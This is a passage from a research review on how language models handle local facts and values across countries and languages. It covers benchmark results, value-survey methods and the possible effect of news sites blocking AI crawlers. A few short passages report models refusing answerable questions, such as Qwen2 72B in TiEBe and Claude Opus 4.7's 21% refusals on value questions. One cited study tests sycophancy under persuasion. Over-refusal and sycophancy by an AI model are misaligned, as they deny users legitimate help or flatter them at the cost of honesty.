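| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 87.0 |

Even the smallest model loses less than 2% in Spanish and Portuguese. The loss in a language with little text, such as Yoruba, varies much more between models. Differences of a few tenths mean little, because Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions behind each score when a safety filter blocked them or the model gave no answer.

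The gap has narrowed while many sites closed. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 98.0% in Spanish and 97.3% in Portuguese in an earlier edition of the page. The two editions may have used different translations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

These scores barely measure knowledge of Brazil or Mexico, because the questions came from the United States. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 professional and community annotators check 2,850 of the original questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and by majority vote, 28% of the questions did. Of the questions tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.3% Latin American culture.

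One culture-dependent question concerns the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales in American states. It asks when a sale carries an implied warranty that the goods suit the buyer's particular purpose. Under the code, the seller must know both the purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. One wrong option includes the buyer's purpose and reliance but omits the seller's knowledge. A Brazilian lawyer could reason well about sales and still choose it, because the right answer depends on American law.

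A culture-neutral question has the same answer in Recife and Chicago. One example describes a machine that makes ball bearings 1.25 centimetres wide. Every morning the staff measure 30 bearings and stop the machine if the average is off by more than 0.02 centimetres. The question is what a Type II error would lead to. A Type II error means keeping a false assumption, here that the machine is set correctly, so the staff would let the machine go on making bearings of the wrong size.

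The split matters when people use the test to choose a model. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on each kind of question and compared those rankings with the ranking on a mixed sample. On average, the culture-neutral questions produced 3.4 changes in rank per language, and the culture-dependent ones produced 5.7. But even the culture-dependent part of the Portuguese version mostly measures how well a model recalls American law and history in Portuguese, so a model could lose everything it had learned from Brazilian newspapers and keep nearly the same score.

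### Questions from local sources

Other researchers write questions about each country from scratch. One of the best-known results is BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of more than 52,000 question-and-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that BLEnD's makers collected questions from people in one country, then translated them and changed the country's name. This produced a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Other questions have no single right answer, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub.

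Branco and colleagues also criticise tests of encyclopedic facts, such as a country's novelists and Nobel laureates. So many websites carry these facts that nearly every model learns them. These tests would therefore barely detect closure, since a model could lose access to every Portuguese newspaper and still learn from other pages who won the Nobel Prize.

School and professional exams offer questions with agreed answers. *INCLUDE* (2024) collected them in 44 languages but labelled only whole exams as regional or universal. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages and labelled each question. The labels distinguish four kinds: questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those about a law of physics; questions whose answer depends on a country's rules, such as the voting age; questions on widely documented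 facts about a place, such as a major war; and questions on facts found mainly in local sources, such as a regional dish or a minor historical figure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original languages, averaged over all 91.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Depends on national rules | Widely documented facts | Facts mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
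| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 |

All the models score lower on questions about facts found mainly in local sources than on questions about widely documented facts. The average drop is 14.5 points for the four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested. This result follows partly from the labelling, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by estimating whether English reference works would cover the answer. Its labels matched those of two human annotators about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 questions. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing languages or countries by their scores, because each country's exams differ in subject and difficulty.

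Apertus is the only model in the table whose builders are known to have removed closed sites' text, including old pages. If this had removed much of the model's local knowledge, its score should drop unusually sharply between the last two columns. It drops 12.9 points, compared with 20.1 for Llama 3.1, which is the same size. This is weak evidence that the removal did little harm, because Apertus scored low on everything and guessing alone gives 25%, so its score had less room to fall.

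All four commercial models also did better on regional questions in the original language than in English translation, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Perhaps they learned these facts from local text and answer more accurately when the question uses the same words. If so, English pages can't fully replace local ones. But GPT-5.5 translated the questions and nobody checked every translation, so mistranslated dish names or legal terms may explain some of the gap.

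### Brazilian exams, law and medicine

Brazil has some of the best local tests in a language other than English, and the leading general models do very well on most of them. The table combines results that Laitz and colleagues published in early 2026 for their Brazilian model, Sabiá-4, and for two American models at high reasoning settings.

| Test | Sabiá-4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
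| 13 Brazilian exams, multiple choice (%) | 86.6 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Bar exam, written part (0–10) | 7.49 | 8.73 | 8.90 |
| Exam for new judges, written part (0–10) | 5.08 | 6.99 | 7.48 |
| Matching excerpts to federal laws (%) | 97.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |

The American models lead on the tests that require reasoning and writing. Sabiá-4 leads only on the last test, in which a model matches an excerpt to one of five laws, or a law to one of five excerpts. Brazil has more than 50,000 federal laws, decrees and provisional measures, and the test includes obscure ones, so it mostly measures memory. DeepSeek's V3.2, another general model, got only 67.3%. A model can therefore pass Brazilian exams and still have large gaps in its memory of Brazilian law. Closed sites are unlikely to have caused these gaps, because the texts of the laws are public.

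Results on free-response questions are similar. On *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.10 out of 10, GPT-5.4 scored 8.92 and Sabiá-4 scored 8.60. The weakest of the 21 models scored 4.18.

Souza (2026), in *Beyond English benchmarks*, gave four models real Brazilian medical cases in both Portuguese and English. The models named the correct diagnosis 7.5 to 12.1 points more often in English. Since the cases were the same, the models evidently had the medical knowledge but used it less well in Portuguese. The English advantage disappeared when the models listed alternative diagnoses, recommended examinations or planned treatment. The models did better on diseases endemic to Brazil than on others. Souza takes this to mean that the training text covers tropical medicine adequately, though some of these diseases may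 simply have more distinctive symptoms. Doctors publish a great deal about these diseases in English, while local subjects such as bus routes in Recife get little English coverage.

### Events by country

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built *TiEBe*, a benchmark about news events, which are closer to what newspapers supply. They took the sources, mostly news articles, linked from Wikipedia pages that list each year's notable events in a country, and had a language model write questions from them. The benchmark has 17,370 questions in English about events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries and the world at large, plus 6,076 translations into the countries' own languages.

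Almeida and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Because some of the models' training data ended in 2023, they also repeated the comparison using only events from before that year. Nine countries still had gaps of 20 points or more. Publishers had hardly begun to block AI crawlers by then, so most of the inequality predates closure.

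The models performed better on events in countries with larger economies. Their performance had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's total GDP, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly, but only 0.15 with its population. This fits the idea that models perform best on the countries that are written about most.

Accuracy differed by less than three points between English and the local language for 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions. The main exceptions were Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where every model did much worse in the local languages, Amharic and Tok Pisin. In most other countries, then, the models' errors came from lacking information about an event and had little to do with the language of the question.

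### Latin American culture and words

Karmim and colleagues took their questions from Wikipedia articles about popular culture, such as which Mexican state is known for the *memela*, a maize dish (Puebla). Every model did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America, though both sets were in Spanish. The gap ranged from 2.2 percentage points for Mistral's largest model to 10.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. All the models did slightly worse still on questions about Brazil, which were in Portuguese. Mistral's largest model scored 87.6% for Spain, 85.4% for Spanish-speaking Latin America and 84.3% for Brazil.

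Blocking can't easily explain this gap, because every answer was on Wikipedia, which anyone may crawl. Repetition is a more likely cause. A model learns a fact better when it appears on many pages, and Spain has far more web pages per person than most of Latin America. The questions about Spain may also have been easier.

Spain leads on vocabulary as well. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested ten models against a database in which local linguists had marked the usual words for 934 concepts. For a car, the database lists six words. Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. In the multiple-choice version, a model picks all the words that people in a given country would use. Kawasaki measures the overlap J between the model's choice and the correct set, then corrects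 it for luck:

adjusted score = (J − expected J) / (1 − expected J)

J is the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model picks *auto* and *carro* for Argentina. One word is right, and the two sets together contain four different words, so J is 1/4. Picking two of the six words at random would also give a J of about 1/4, so the adjusted score is zero. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 0.346.

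In the multiple-choice version, Spain had the highest score for nine of the ten models, and Chile had the lowest for all ten. Lack of text is a poor explanation for Chile's result, because Chile's domain has more pages per person than Mexico's or Argentina's. Kawasaki found that scores in this version depended more on how far a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's. In a yes-or-no version, the amount of online material generally mattered more. The order of countries also changed, with Equatorial Guinea third in the multiple-choice version but last on average in the yes-or-no one, so a single ranking is unreliable, though Spain led in both. *It's the same but not the same* (2025), which also tested grammar, found that models recognised the Spanish of Spain best and did surprisingly badly on Mexican Spanish.

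### Basque, Galician, Catalan and Guaraní

*BertaQA* (2024) contains questions in Basque and English, some about Basque culture (local) and others about the wider world (global). *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, answering in Basque, got 91.0% of the global questions right and 74.8% of the local ones. Its global score shows that it can read Basque, so the 16-point gap must come from missing local knowledge or harder local questions. Branco and colleagues suspect that the test inflates models' scores, because many local questions contain Basque names that hint at the answer.

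Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on the 350 Galician questions in INCLUDE-2.0, but it got only 31.7% right, little better than guessing. It scored 45.1% in Ewe, a Ghanaian language with far less text online. Galician is so close to Portuguese that language-identification programs confuse the two, so a model that reads Portuguese well should understand the questions. Errors in the answer key or in the extraction of the exams seem at least as likely to explain the low score as ignorance of Galicia.

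The collection has no Catalan questions. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on the languages of Spain and Latin America, describes an earlier comparison on eight Catalan datasets, but that comparison tested only five models, from an older generation than today's chatbots. FineWeb-2 has about seven times as many documents in Catalan as in Galician, so one would expect models to do better in Catalan, but these tests can't confirm that.

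Guaraní is the best-tested indigenous language of Latin America here, with 2,897 exam questions from Paraguay. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. Of the Paraguayan questions about local and widely documented facts, 17.4% were knowledge-dark, compared with 13.6% worldwide. This count has exactly as many Paraguayan questions as the Guaraní set, so the figure probably describes Guaraní and not Paraguayan Spanish. Among countries with many questions, Ghana (34.2%) and Nigeria (30.0%) had the highest shares. Blocking is an unlikely cause in these two countries, because most of their questions are in languages with hardly any web text to block.

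### Explanations other than closure

A model may fail a question in Portuguese because it has trouble with the language or because it never learned the fact. Trouble with the language may come from tokenisation that splits words into many small pieces, or from post-training mostly in English, which may leave the model less able to use facts it has learned when working in other languages.

Romanou and colleagues use a subtraction to isolate these causes. They take the questions that a model answers correctly in English and calculate D, the share of them that it gets wrong in the original language. They do this for regional questions and for questions with the same answer everywhere:

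Δ = D(regional) − D(same answer everywhere)

Problems with tokenisation or English post-training should affect physics about as much as local history, so subtracting D on other questions from D on regional ones should remove most of their effect. For Qwen 3 32B, D was 32.7% on regional questions and 26.9% on the others, giving a Δ of 5.8 points, the largest of any model. For the four commercial models, Δ was between −1.5 and 0.9. General difficulty with the other language therefore seems to be the main reason a model answers a question correctly only in English.

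This subtraction can't detect the damage that closure would do. If the only newspaper that reported a Recife council vote blocks crawlers, a model will fail a question about the vote in both Portuguese and English. The calculation counts only questions answered correctly in English, so it will exclude this one. The knowledge-dark share would include it, but that share also includes facts that nobody ever put online and questions with wrong answer keys.

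Post-training can also lower a model's score by making it refuse questions it could answer. In TiEBe, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it refused to answer more often, and the test counts refusals as errors. Bad translations can also make scores understate what a model knows, so *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a cultural test covering 79 models, used human ratings to find and remove them.

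When a chatbot can search the web, its errors may come from the search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) traced errors on Hindi news questions to the chatbots' reliance on English sources with different details, although the chatbots understood Hindi well. A test of what models learned in training therefore has to turn web search off.

### How to test for closure

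The best sign of closure would be a gap that opens after 2023 and mainly affects facts reported only by outlets that block AI crawlers. A researcher could look for this gap in a single country and language by checking which outlets reported each fact and using the Internet Archive's old robots.txt files to find when those outlets began blocking. The table shows invented results for a model trained well after the last event.

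| Facts reported only by | Correct, events before the blocks | Correct, events after the blocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that blocked | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Outlets that stayed open | 58% | 50% | −8 |

Models usually know less about recent events, because fewer pages have discussed them yet. The open outlets show how large that ordinary decline is, and the estimated effect of closure is the difference between the two changes:

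(40 − 60) − (50 − 58) = −12 points

As in Zhao and Berman's traffic study, the estimate holds only if both groups would have declined equally without the blocks, but the outlets that block are not a random selection. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual accuracy disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Other sites probably repeat stories from reliable outlets more often, which would hide part of the loss.

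Comparing models from different companies would make the test more convincing. OpenAI has licensed articles from Prisa, which publishes *El País*, so its models should lose less accuracy on facts that only *El País* reported than models from a company that respects the newspaper's robots.txt file and has no licence. If all companies' models declined equally, a cause other than closure would be more likely.

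Nobody appears to have published such a test in any language. Fan and colleagues came closest by asking models questions about *New York Times* articles, but the small difference they found could have been due to chance. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* examined training data instead, and found that the share of tokens from highly factual sources in FineWeb, the English corpus, fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Blocking could have caused the fall, but so could a crawler that visited more sites of other kinds. The finding also doesn't show whether models know less as a result.

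TiEBe has most of what is needed to test the effect of web closure, since each question has a date, a country and a source, but its results so far can't settle whether closure lowered accuracy. Accuracy was stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell sharply for 2023 to 2025. The models' training cutoffs evidently explain much of that fall, although it also fits the pattern expected from closure. Several of the models had cutoffs in 2023, and GPT-4.1, trained on text up to mid-2024, beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set but by only two on events before 2023.

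The way Almeida and colleagues collected the questions also makes it harder to test for the effects of closure. They lost about 4,000 events whose sources they could not retrieve, in some cases because a site blocked scrapers. The facts most exposed to closure are therefore the most likely to be missing, just as sites that block CCBot are missing from lists based on Common Crawl.

The Portuguese and Spanish samples are also small. Brazil has 169 different questions about events from 2023 onwards and 368 about earlier ones. If half of each group came from blocked outlets, the margin of error on the estimated effect would be about 18 points either way, so a 12-point loss could not be distinguished from chance. Portugal has only 33 recent questions. Almeida and colleagues suggest drawing future questions from regional news archives, which could provide larger samples and include facts too local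 for Wikipedia's yearly lists.

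## Surveys of the values that models express in different languages

Questions about values, such as whether children should learn obedience, have no right answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Its latest wave covered 66 countries, with more than 1,000 people in each.

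### How researchers score a model against a country

A researcher puts a survey question to a model and records what percentage of its answers goes to each option. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to write out the percentages themselves. They scored each model against each country with this formula, averaged over 144 questions:

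score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other (statisticians call it the Wasserstein distance). The table uses invented answers to a real survey statement, "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do."

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Score |
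|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.90 |

To match the country's answers, 10% of model A's answers have to move between the first two options, 30% between the middle two, and 30% between the last two. That averages 0.7 steps per answer, which gives a score of 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77. Model B scores higher even though it spreads its answers evenly, as if it knew nothing about the country, so a model can get a high score without favoring any option.

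### The first studies

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They tested an Anthropic model trained mostly on English text and on ratings by North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model also concentrated its probability on a single answer much more than any population concentrated its responses. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of about 1%.

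Durmus and colleagues then asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not move closer to those of speakers of these languages. Asking how a Russian would answer did move them closer to Russian views, but often too far. For example, the model almost never called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable without that instruction, but the figure rose to 74% with it, compared with about 31% of Russians.

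*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; later extended to GPT-4o) used a simpler measure. Political scientists have long used ten survey questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival to self-expression (roughly, from a concern with security to tolerance and personal freedom), and the other from traditional to secular values. The study placed five OpenAI models on this map and measured each model's straight-line distance from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10).

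GPT-4o's answers moved closer to those of 71% of the countries when the prompt told it to answer as an average person from each country. The distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose to 2.43. The instruction seems to have made the model exaggerate each country's distinctive traits, which helps if the country is far from the model's usual answers and hurts if it is close.

### Results for newer models

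Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested eight models, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. They give the most detail for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile, and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. They suggest that the large supply of English and Spanish text explains the high scores for the United States and Chile. Chile's score is less impressive than it looks because the average of all countries' answers matched Chile better than the model did. Slovakia and Mongolia also scored high despite having far less text, while China did not score high even though DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well.

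Studies disagree about whether asking in the local language helps. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that it raised the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries and eight languages. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found almost no benefit when they asked four models 101 questions in seven languages, including Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. The table shows how much closer the answers were to the survey than the model's ordinary English answers, which were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1.

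| Model | Local language only | User names their country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

The two teams probably disagree because they set different tasks. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for percentages, which a model answering in German may treat as a request to describe Germans. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer, which invites the model to give its own. If so, models contain information about a population's values that they do not use when a member of that population simply asks a question.

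Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest improvements on religion and the smallest on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. Colombia was among the countries where asking for a prediction helped most, but GPT-5.4 still predicted that Colombians and Argentines are more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they are less optimistic. Three models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi predicted no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. At least two of the three are far smaller, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the value of local text.

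The best evidence on Portuguese comes from *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025), which asked models in Portuguese, Danish, Dutch and English to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and counted how many of the imagined people were in favour. It compared the Portuguese answers with surveys from Brazil, Portugal and the United States. Google's Gemma models came closer to the survey results when they were better at Portuguese, but OpenAI's models did not. A model's consistency from one attempt to the next predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skill did, and all the models were less consistent than repeated samples of real people.

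The most recent data for Spain and Portugal come from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. The models were closest to Swedes and furthest from Bulgarians, with Spaniards and Portuguese in between. The gap between the two extremes was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the questions were in English, so the study does not show how the models answer a Spaniard in Spanish.

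Overall scores in that study ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, but they also chose the middle of the scale most often, which may account for part of their lead. Similarly, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' descriptions of different countries' values clustered near the middle of each scale, unlike the survey results.

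### Online text and errors about a country's values

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked whether models reproduce a people's values better when more text in its language is online. If so, web closure could affect how well models reproduce values as well as facts.

The team chose 21 pairs of a country and a language, including Brazil with Portuguese and Peru with Spanish. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in each language and told the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. For example, if Kenyans interviewed in Swahili gave the statement that having children is a duty towards society an average rating of 8 out of 10 and the model answered 4, the difference would be (8 − 4) / 8, or 50%, which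 counts as an error.

The logarithm of a language's share of websites explained 44% of the variance in the pairs' error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo (correlations of about −0.66 and −0.85). The error rate for the languages with the least text was more than five times that for the languages with the most. In low-resource languages, error rates were highest for security, ethics and political systems.

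The correlation is strong but has several possible causes. Kazemi and colleagues did not control for national income or for a country's cultural similarity to rich countries. Nearly all the languages in their sample with little text, such as Hausa, Amharic, Burmese and Tajik, are spoken in poor countries whose values also differ most from the models' usual answers. Even a model with no knowledge of any country would therefore probably make more errors about Nigeria than about Germany. The team also left out Mandarin, which has plenty of websites but had an unusually high error rate. Including it would presumably have weakened the correlation.

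The error rule also adds some noise. If the survey average is 8 and the model answers 6, the difference is 25% and does not count as an error. If the question's scale is reversed, so that 8 becomes 3 and 6 becomes 5, the difference is 67% and counts as one. Kazemi and colleagues varied the 50% threshold and found a similar pattern at nearby values, but changing the threshold does not remove this problem.

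The correlation weakened when the team removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, and they suggest that Peru and Brazil benefit from text written elsewhere in the same language. If so, Peruvian sites could close without much effect on this score as long as sites in Spain and Mexico stayed open. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, errors in low-resource languages fell by about ten percentage points relative to those in high-resource ones. The web did not change that much between the two releases, so the company's choices about data and training probably explain the improvement.

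Even if the whole correlation were causal, the predicted effect of closure would be very small. Spanish has about 59,000 times as many websites as Hausa, a difference of 4.8 on the logarithmic scale. Closing 4% of Spanish sites would reduce that difference by 0.018, or less than half a percent, and closing half of them would reduce it by about 6%. But this calculation counts every site equally, and a country's newspaper sites probably contain far more of its political argument than its shop sites do.

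### Pretraining or post-training

Researchers disagree about whether a model's expressed values come from pretraining or from post-training. Web closure mainly affects pretraining text, so it is more likely to influence those values if they come from pretraining.

The best evidence that pretraining shapes the values a model expresses comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). A reward model scores answers during post-training, and developers usually make one by adapting a language model. The team compared reward models built from Meta's Llama with others built from Google's Gemma. The Llama versions favoured words about agency (pursuing goals), while the Gemma versions favoured words about communion (getting on with others). The difference remained even with identical preference data and training, and the team traced it to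 the original pretrained models. Raters' preferences therefore do not fully replace what a model learned in pretraining.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models distinguish five kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, before post-training, and that post-training strengthens or weakens some of these distinctions. This is weaker evidence about values, because a model can represent the difference between loyalty and fairness without favouring either.

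In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through post-training. At each stage they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The first step of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, changed the answers most. Training one Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on a different set of examples instead, its neutral share hardly rose, and its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

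The next step, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the model's positions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the two answers in a standard pair tend to express the same values, so the model gets little signal about which values to prefer. Pairs built to differ in values could change its positions too. Even standard pairs sometimes caused sizable changes, such as a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change with one method.

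*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also points to post-training. It applied five kinds of post-training to three base models from different developers. When the training data covered a question about political parties, all three models ended up with preferences of almost the same strength. When it did not, the preferences of the Llama and Qwen models were only about half as strong.

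Together, these findings suggest that pretraining gives a model a range of positions and a slight lean, and that a small amount of post-training can then determine which position it states on the topics covered. The lean from pretraining probably matters more on topics that post-training doesn't cover. These could include many Brazilian disputes, such as those over land reform and university racial quotas, which people writing example answers in California are unlikely to have addressed.

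Post-training in English also affects answers in other languages. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used an additional training stage to teach models compassion for animals, then post-trained them in English, some on general helpfulness and others on code. The models trained on code kept more of the compassion than those trained on helpfulness, by 32 percentage points on English questions and 26 on questions in other languages. A company that sets a model's values in English therefore also sets them to a large extent in Portuguese, whatever the Portuguese training text contained.

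Neither side has tested how a country's own text affects the values a model expresses. Durmus and colleagues found that more training on human ratings did not noticeably change whose opinions their model matched. This suggests that pretraining matters, but both stages used mostly English. Settling the question for Portuguese would require pretraining two models with different Brazilian text, giving them the same post-training, and comparing their answers to questions about values.

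### Whether the answers mean anything

A third possibility is that many of the measured values come from how the question is laid out. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, including Brazil and Mexico. Two studies that differ only in layout could therefore disagree about whether a model is closer to Mexicans or to the French.

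Researchers re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between saving people in two countries, but it chose "no preference" every time the researchers added that option.

Wightman and colleagues partly address this problem. They asked each question 20 times and found that some models often changed their answers. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on only 15% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they recalculated the results with different samples of these answers, the overall scores changed considerably, but the ranking of groups and countries stayed much the same. The finding that models are closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians therefore seems sound, although a model's exact distance from a country such as Portugal means little. However, they did not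 vary the wording or layout of the questions, which caused the largest shifts in Khan and colleagues' study.

Even a stable answer may not predict what a chatbot does in conversation. People's survey answers correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that direct questions about values can also trigger safety training, which makes the model decline or give a stock reply. In Wightman and colleagues' study, 21% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies were refusals or invalid answers. The team dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions, so the results leave out some of the most contentious questions.

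Khan and colleagues tried a more realistic task, in which models chose between cover letters written in different cultural styles. The models' preferences changed a great deal when they had to give reasons first. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests models in Brazilian Portuguese on Brazilian topics. A simulated user argues with the model over several turns, rather than giving it a questionnaire, and applies more pressure when it avoids the subject. In some versions the user never asks for an opinion, and the model's leaning shows in how it responds to the arguments. This is much closer to what a person in Recife might do, and tests like it are probably the best way to look for an effect of closure.

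### What closure could change

Web closure is unlikely to change a chatbot's default opinions much. A small set of example answers can move a model's position on immigration by 38 points, and companies write or choose those examples whether or not *Folha de S.Paulo* blocks their crawlers. This influence extends to local models. Portugal's Amália was trained partly on answers generated by Google's Gemma, so it probably picked up some of Gemma's values.

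Closure could do more harm to a model's ability to explain what people in a country think and why. News reports, columns and readers' letters contain the reasons Brazilians give for and against a policy, and the events they have in mind. In tests on Spanish and Chinese culture, *CultureScope* (2025) found that a model's understanding depends on what it knows about the culture, and that skill in the language is not enough. Longer reasoning did not reliably make up for missing knowledge. Models are already bad at predicting people's views on courts, elections and corruption, which local newspapers cover more than almost anyone else. If newspapers close their sites to crawlers, this weakness would probably grow first.

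Value surveys could easily miss such a loss because the results of the World Values Survey are public, and Wightman and colleagues suspect that models have memorised many of them. A model could learn from an English report what percentage of Brazilians trust the police without being trained on any Brazilian articles about policing. Its score for Brazil would stay the same, but it could offer little explanation if a user asked why people in a poor district distrust the police.

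The loss could also change the balance of political views in the remaining text, especially if the outlets that stay open have different politics from those that close. The direction of the change is hard to predict. Kazemi and colleagues point out that people who write online differ from the rest of their country in age, class and gender. In countries with heavy censorship, online text may also not show what people believe. Newspaper columnists do not represent the general public either, so a model that lost their columns might move closer to the national average on a survey while becoming worse at explaining any of the views behind it.

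The experiments that trained models with and without restricted text tested knowledge and skills, so they do not show whether the models' opinions changed. Surveying the same pairs of models could show this with little extra work, because the models are already trained.

### Whether a model should match its country

Supporters of culturally situated alignment want a chatbot's judgements to fit the community it serves. They worry about practical harms as well as survey scores. Tao and colleagues point out that people now write emails and posts with a chatbot's help, and may end up expressing values that are not their own. Kazemi and colleagues add that a moderation system that does not understand local norms can remove harmless posts and leave harmful ones up.

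The main objection is that a country does not have one set of values. Wightman and colleagues calculated how well each model matched each person and found that a person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model. At least 72% of the variation was therefore between people in the same country. Models better matched people who were educated, comfortably off and not religious. The gap in how well models matched Protestants and Muslims (0.05) was more than half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. A model tuned to the Portuguese average could still poorly match both a devout pensioner in a village and an unemployed graduate in Lisbon.

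Countries still matter. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. But how much a person's country explained depended on which questions were counted as being about values. For most models, it explained much less on 21 abstract questions, such as how important loyalty or success is, than when the questions also covered climate change, the European Union and similar topics.

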